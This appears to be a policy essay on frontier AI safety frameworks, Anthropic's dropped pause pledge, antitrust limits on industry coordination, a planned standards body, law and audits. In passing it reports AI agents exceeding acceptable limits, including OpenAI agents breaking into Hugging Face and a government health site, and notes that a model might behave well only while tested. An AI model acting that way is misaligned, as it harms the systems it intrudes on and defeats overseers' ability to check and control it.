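The timing of xAI's revision makes it look worse. Its February 2025 draft included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 came out in July with cybersecurity results that exceeded them, and the final framework, published in August, omitted them. xAI may have decided that the thresholds were badly chosen, but without an explanation outsiders cannot tell whether it dropped them for that reason or because Grok 4 had exceeded them.

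A company can also drop a practice without announcing it. OpenAI's first framework included a team dedicated to finding new categories of risk. When Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 current frameworks, nine scored zero for commitments of this kind and the other three scored 10% or less. OpenAI's staff may still do the work, since a company can simplify a document without changing what its employees do.

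Google DeepMind's revision also comes closest to strengthening a framework. Version 3.0, published in September 2025, added the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale and said more about the risk that a model might resist human control. METR's comparison lists more types of threat for Google DeepMind than for any other company. The framework now covers more risks, but in less precise terms. If the company tests for the added risks, that is new adoption and probably worth more than the lost detail, but the vaguer wording makes it harder for outsiders to check whether it does.

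### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic, the company with the highest score, made the most disputed revision. Under its original policy, it pledged to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place in time. It dropped this pledge in February 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company would no longer stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

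Anthropic gave detailed reasons for changing its policy, and Stelling and colleagues contrast this with the unexplained changes elsewhere. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's main argument, which is that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic had hoped that its policy would become an industry standard or lead to laws, and said this had only partly happened. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

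Zvi Mowshowitz, an outside blogger who writes as thezvi, made the opposing case in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly and in advance, but argues that the company broke promises others had relied on, which will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. He says some observers now think that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything.

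Both arguments are reasonable. A pause by one company would achieve little if its rivals overtook it, and Anthropic would have borne the consequences. But everyone knew about competition in 2023, and a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing hurts the company. Brau and Carraro's work on industries with few firms suggests a compromise. A pledge that takes effect once a minimum number of rivals have signed it would answer part of each objection.

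Google DeepMind's new policy, version 3.0, also makes it easier for weaker safeguards to spread, because it lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. If several developers set their standards by one another, a single company that lowers its safeguards gives the rest a reason to follow. In the diffusion model, each company that drops a practice would then raise the dropout rate for the others.

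Anthropic kept parts of its old policy. thezvi lists several results that outlasted the pledge, including stronger safeguards on Anthropic's own models and the frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind later wrote. California and New York have since written the idea of a framework into law. The new version of the policy also added regular risk reports with outside review and a public list of goals with target dates.

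The company has met at least one of those goals. In February 2026 it planned to develop an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that was at least as good as all the participants in its public rewards programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October, almost three months ahead of schedule, after comparing an automated system with the results of that programme. The company judged its own success, but a goal with a date and a test is much easier to check than a promise to act responsibly.

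Frequent policy revisions make follow-up harder. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from version 3.0 onwards. Stelling and colleagues gave version 2.2 the highest score in their study, 34%, but Anthropic no longer uses that version.

### A pause without a pledge

Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models even though it had dropped the pledge nine months earlier. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause on 30 November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company had also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 technical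 staff to projects such as alignment, which means making models behave as people intend. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay.

A researcher who scored only the policy would have recorded a decline in February and missed the November decision unless the company wrote it into a later version. This is the reverse of symbolic adoption, in which a company writes down a practice it does not follow.

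The pause is weak evidence of a lasting practice, though. Anthropic chose when to begin it and can choose when to end it, and the account of what changed comes from the company. Anthropic was also under unusual pressure after the summer's incidents and had gone public less than two weeks earlier. The old pledge was meant to apply when the company might not want to pause, and a voluntary delay does not test that.

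Anthropic may put part of the new approach in writing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's recent actions as first steps that it hopes to formalise, and calls for legislation on the same principles. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company plans to have a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027. A law would have the advantage of binding Anthropic's competitors too, which the original pledge did not.

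### Companies that never signed

None of these studies has a comparison group, so they cannot show how much of the adoption was due to the commitments. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had made the White House commitments, though they could have scored xAI and Mistral, which had not, on the same 30 indicators. Stelling and colleagues mention that Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published frameworks, but this does not show that signing led companies to publish, because companies that already wanted to publish were also the most likely to sign.

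Eight of the 12 companies had also made the White House commitments, and their framework scores average 21%, compared with 15% for the other four. The gap is small, and the first group includes most of the richest companies, so this rough comparison doesn't show that the commitments raised scores.

Even a better comparison between companies that signed a commitment and companies that didn't could understate the commitment's effect, because practices may spread from one group to the other. Amodei claims that competitors often adopt one of Anthropic's practices after a few job candidates say they chose Anthropic because of it. If he is right, companies that never signed may have adopted some of the promised practices from those that did. But he is describing his own company's influence and gives no figures.

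G42, one of the companies in the rough comparison, had something like a coach. SaferAI, the organisation where Stelling and colleagues did their study, had helped it write its framework. G42 never made the White House commitments, but its framework scored 24%, higher than those of six of the eight companies that did. It may have scored well because expert help improves a framework, or because the helpers and the examiners shared an idea of what makes a good one. Examiners from another organisation could help to settle that, but they would still have to visit G42 to learn whether anyone follows the framework.

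## How far the evidence carries over to AI developers

Nobody has shown whether AI developers keep up a practice once outside support ends, so a convenor would have to rely mostly on evidence from hospitals and factories. How well that evidence applies depends on the practice. Competition law also limits what rival developers can do together.

### Practices without a track record

The best health collaboratives spread treatments that trials had already tested. Few AI safety practices have that kind of evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) explains that most AI research has to show that a system can do something, while safety research has to show that a system will not do something harmful, even when someone tries to make it. No finite number of tests can prove that, and a capable model might behave well only while it is being tested.

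Navaie also examined ten papers on alignment. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its main result. The study was a small pilot, and one person scored the papers. The true share of papers with such checks could be as high as 28%, which would still be low.

Many of the practices a convenor might choose came from outside alignment research. Access controls, emergency plans and audit committees have long records in other industries, and AI companies employ the same kinds of people as other companies. A convenor could begin with these practices and wait to address the containment of capable agents until somebody has shown what works.

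Experts also broadly favour some of the things a collaborative does. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank ways of improving AI security. Sharing information about threats and incidents came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. These rankings are opinions about what would help, and some of the researchers disclose that they work for companies that could profit from the recommendations.

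### Something to count

Michigan's intensive-care units could all count infections per 1,000 catheter days. AI developers have no equivalent measure, and Navaie points out that researchers lack base rates for catastrophic failures and clear definitions of them.

Smaller failures are no longer rare. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents had gone beyond acceptable limits.

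Incident counts need a denominator, such as hours of agent activity, and developers would have to agree on one. A company that gives its agents harder tasks will probably have more incidents, even if it is just as careful. It is also uncertain whether a fall in small incidents would make a catastrophe less likely.

A convenor could instead measure whether developers follow the practice, for example by planting test incidents. Health collaboratives changed what staff did more reliably than they changed patients' health, so this would measure what a collaborative is best at changing, but it would not show that the practice had made anyone safer.

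### Rivals with a shared problem

Competition slowed the spread of valuable information among companies in Nanchang, and AI developers have far more money at stake. They have still cooperated when they had little to lose. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models in 2025. The public could already use these models, so neither company had to show its rival anything unreleased.

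In September 2026, Elon Musk proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release. That would require much more willingness to cooperate. Mark Zuckerberg argued that developers already have strong reasons to move at a safe pace without coordinating.

AI developers can gain from a rival's better containment, which gives them a reason to help one another that the English stroke hospitals lacked. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the whole industry came under pressure, including companies that were not involved. Developers have less reason to share practices that would give away commercial secrets.

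### A group small enough for one room

A small group makes teaching easier. The Colombian consultants worked with three to eight firms at a time, so every frontier developer would fit into one group of that size. Each developer could also quickly see whether the others had adopted a practice.

The disadvantage is that each refusal matters, because the developer that stays out might have the most dangerous model. A developer's failure could also harm people who have never used its products, whereas a hospital's failures mostly harm its own patients.

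The small number of frontier developers also causes a legal problem. Until December 2024, guidelines from the two federal competition agencies described "safety zones" for joint projects. One covered partners with no more than 20% of a market, and another covered research projects with at least three independent alternatives. Felstead doubts that frontier developers would have qualified. A collaborative that recruited every developer would leave no independent alternatives.

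### Practices that go out of date

Handwashing works as well as it did 20 years ago, but a test designed for last year's AI model may miss what this year's can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models and the software around them.

Collaboratives are slow compared with the pace of AI development. English hospitals needed nine or ten months to put a new practice in place. If a developer took ten months to establish a test, and the test stopped being useful 18 months after the work began, the developer would get only eight months of benefit. If it then switched to a better test, its testing would have improved, but an evaluator looking for the original test would record that the practice had been discontinued.

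Other practices go out of date more slowly. For example, a rule that someone outside the product team must approve each release doesn't depend on how the model works. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking governance and safety culture periodically, and reviewing systems again after a new release or a serious incident.

A convenor could therefore define a practice by its purpose, such as testing every new model with the best available method, and have someone keep the list of methods up to date. But broad wording makes it easier for developers to adopt a practice only symbolically, so the convenor would need to check which method each developer had used and when that method last changed.

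### When cooperation looks like collusion

The main American competition law, the Sherman Act of 1890, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Felstead thinks courts would probably allow most safety cooperation, including testing one another's models and sharing incident reports. Companies would have to avoid exchanging sensitive commercial information, such as prices and release dates.

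An agreement to pause development is much riskier because it limits what companies produce. Felstead considers four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers stop work after a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

| Version | What developers do | Legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each decides alone | Little |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract to pause | Considerable, because courts may treat it as a limit on output |
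| Shared auditor | Each agrees with the same auditor to pause if anyone's model fails | Uncertain, though independent and objective tests would help |
| Legal requirement | They obey a law or regulation | None |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 gives some protection against antitrust claims by making courts apply the rule of reason to joint research and to organisations that write standards. Participants that notify the government can also limit any damages to the actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount. But the Act does not protect agreements to limit output. Felstead suggests an exception for safety pauses that are open, temporary and subject to review.

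A government convenor could therefore probably hold a meeting on how to investigate incidents, with a lawyer present to keep the discussion away from prices and launch plans. It could not safely use the same meeting to get companies to agree to delay a launch. A cautious company might stay away even from lawful meetings to avoid the cost of defending itself.

### Four subscribers sue

On 18 September 2026, four paying customers of AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this made subscriptions less valuable (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The customers want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

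The case rests largely on 12 September, when Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers asked governments to support a slowdown. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

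The main difficulty will probably be proving an agreement. Felstead notes that American courts have not treated rivals as conspirators merely for watching and following one another. Public support for an essay falls short of a contract, although private messages could provide evidence of an agreement.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for one. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so they could coordinate a slowdown.

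Officials were unenthusiastic about an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's competition division, offered to meet any developer with a concern. His predecessor, Jonathan Kanter, said genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it.

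Much of this disagreement disappears once sharing information is distinguished from agreeing to slow development. In 2014 the two agencies reassured companies that they could exchange technical information about cyberattacks. A similar statement could cover AI incidents, but it would not settle whether companies may agree on the pace of development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also concludes that existing law protects such agreements only in part. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether companies needed special protection.

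Official reassurance has limits in any case. Private plaintiffs can sue whatever the agencies think, as these subscribers did.

### Thin cover from the White House

The president signed the White House Accord, in which rival companies promised to meet, but it may help only a little. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the companies say what they "will" do only in that promise, and elsewhere say what they "believe" each company "should" do.

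A company could argue that the signature shows the meetings had official support and a safety purpose, which might make a court more sympathetic under the rule of reason. But National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the document imposes no legal duty and puts no agency in charge, so a company that limited its output could not defend itself by saying it was obeying the law.

The government has not relaxed its enforcement either. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC is investigating whether several leading AI companies have engaged in unfair or deceptive practices. Ferguson is also vice-chair of the White House task force on using existing liability laws against AI companies. The Accord therefore gives companies a little protection from enforcement if they share safety practices, which probably needs little protection,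 and almost none if they agree to slow down.

### Handing over to an industry body

When a collaborative ends, an industry body could take over its meetings and measurements. The Frontier Model Forum already includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and announced a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Felstead found very few public details of how it works, so outsiders cannot judge whether it has changed what members do.

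A new standards body might go further. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create one (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies are modelling it on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American brokers. They had first wanted federal oversight (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

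The news site The Information later reported that the three companies hoped to open the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. According to a Chinese summary by 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, the authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors and work out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. The planners had not decided whether it would test models itself or how it would divide that work with CAISI, the US government's testing centre.

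Infection rates in Michigan's hospitals stayed low for a decade while their association kept them meeting, which shows what an industry body can achieve. An industry body could also hire scarce experts at industry salaries. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) mentions concerns that the government's testers don't have enough expertise or money.

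But FINRA has powers that the planned authority would lack. American law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and a federal commission oversees it. An AI developer could leave the authority, as 13 of Michigan's intensive-care units left their association when it began to charge a fee. The authority's first assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, although they could face its standards later. Some people in the industry fear that the authority's founders would write rules that shut out competitors.

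### Writing the practice into law

A law can reach companies that would leave a collaborative. It also reduces the disadvantage of being careful, because rivals have to do the same work, and it avoids the competition problem. The case for law is therefore strongest for practices that cost money and bring a company no obvious benefit.

California's SB 53 takes a fairly light approach. According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Ziosi 2026), developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since followed with similar frameworks.

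This flexibility lets developers replace outdated tests without waiting for legislators. It also lets them choose practices that suit them, so those practices need to be checked well. According to the Carnegie study, California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. The study is meant to guide the law's implementation, so it is a better source on what the law needs than on how developers have responded. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

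The European Union combines a voluntary code with a binding law. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice gives developers one accepted way to meet these requirements. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act still applies to both companies, whereas a company that leaves an ordinary collaborative has no such legal duty.

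Legislation is slow and often follows a failure. Rules on organ donation and automatic braking came years after the voluntary programmes. Australia announced plans for a frontier AI law on 10 November 2026, the same day it released recommendations from a review of how an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that companies would have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly to the government. The announcement did not include a start date or specify which models the law would cover.

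### Auditors, insurers and public buyers

Outside pressure can also come from organisations that do business with developers. Brundage and colleagues propose audits in which independent experts see confidential records, interview staff and compare a company's claims with what it does. Such audits would address symbolic adoption more directly than another published policy.

The paper defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which it recommends that the leading developers reach soon, relies less on what companies say about themselves. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels, and only at the fourth could auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

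Audits can become box-ticking too, especially if the company chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want rules to stop companies from picking auditors they expect to be favourable, and a separate body to inspect the auditors. Several of the group work for organisations that assess AI systems or insure against their failures, so they have an interest in the auditing market growing. The Accord gives auditors a role but does not name them or specify what they must test.

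Insurers could charge less to companies that pass their inspections. But insurers normally set prices from past losses, and there are hardly any from AI catastrophes. The inspections might do more to maintain a company's ordinary security than to prevent the worst accidents.

Governments can also refuse to buy from any developer that has not had a recent audit. This requires a contract clause rather than a new law for the whole industry, and the requirement would last as long as the government kept buying. It would have little effect on a developer that earns almost all its money elsewhere, and a government that urgently wanted a particular model might waive it.

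A convenor could prepare for all three kinds of support by agreeing on one definition of the practice that an industry body can teach, a law can cite and an auditor can check. If the three definitions differed, developers might spend more time on paperwork than on the practice.

### What shared measurement would solve

In November 2026, OpenAI complained that it was increasingly making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". It said its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models had come "at a real competitive cost".

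OpenAI responded by publishing figures on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It called perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and proposed using it, with other tests, to decide when developers must show stronger safeguards. For the first threshold, it suggested judging those safeguards mainly by whether people can still monitor the model.

Perplexity could help developers agree on when a practice should begin, but it doesn't show whether anyone has adopted the practice. Scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same text and method, and a developer could improve its score by training on that text. A collaborative would need separate figures on safeguards, such as how often each company's monitors catch planted incidents.

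Those figures would tell a careful company whether it was alone, but the answer might not make it more careful. Suppose a company values a safety measure at 10. The measure costs it 5 if its rivals adopt it too and 20 if they don't. If p is the probability that they do, the expected cost is:

5p + 20(1 − p) = 20 − 15p

The company adopts the measure when this is below 10, which happens when p, the chance that its rivals adopt it, is above two thirds. A company that puts p at 50% doesn't adopt the measure, but would if it learned that its rivals had. If it puts p at 80%, it goes ahead, but would stop on learning that they hadn't.

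Publishing the figures can therefore spread good practice or bad, depending on what they show. A convenor could reduce the danger by asking each company to promise, before anyone sees the results, to adopt the measure if enough others do. Such a promise is probably lawful for a measure like planting test incidents. If the measure would delay a model's release, the promise could look like an agreement to limit output, and the companies might need a law allowing it before they could make it without legal risk.
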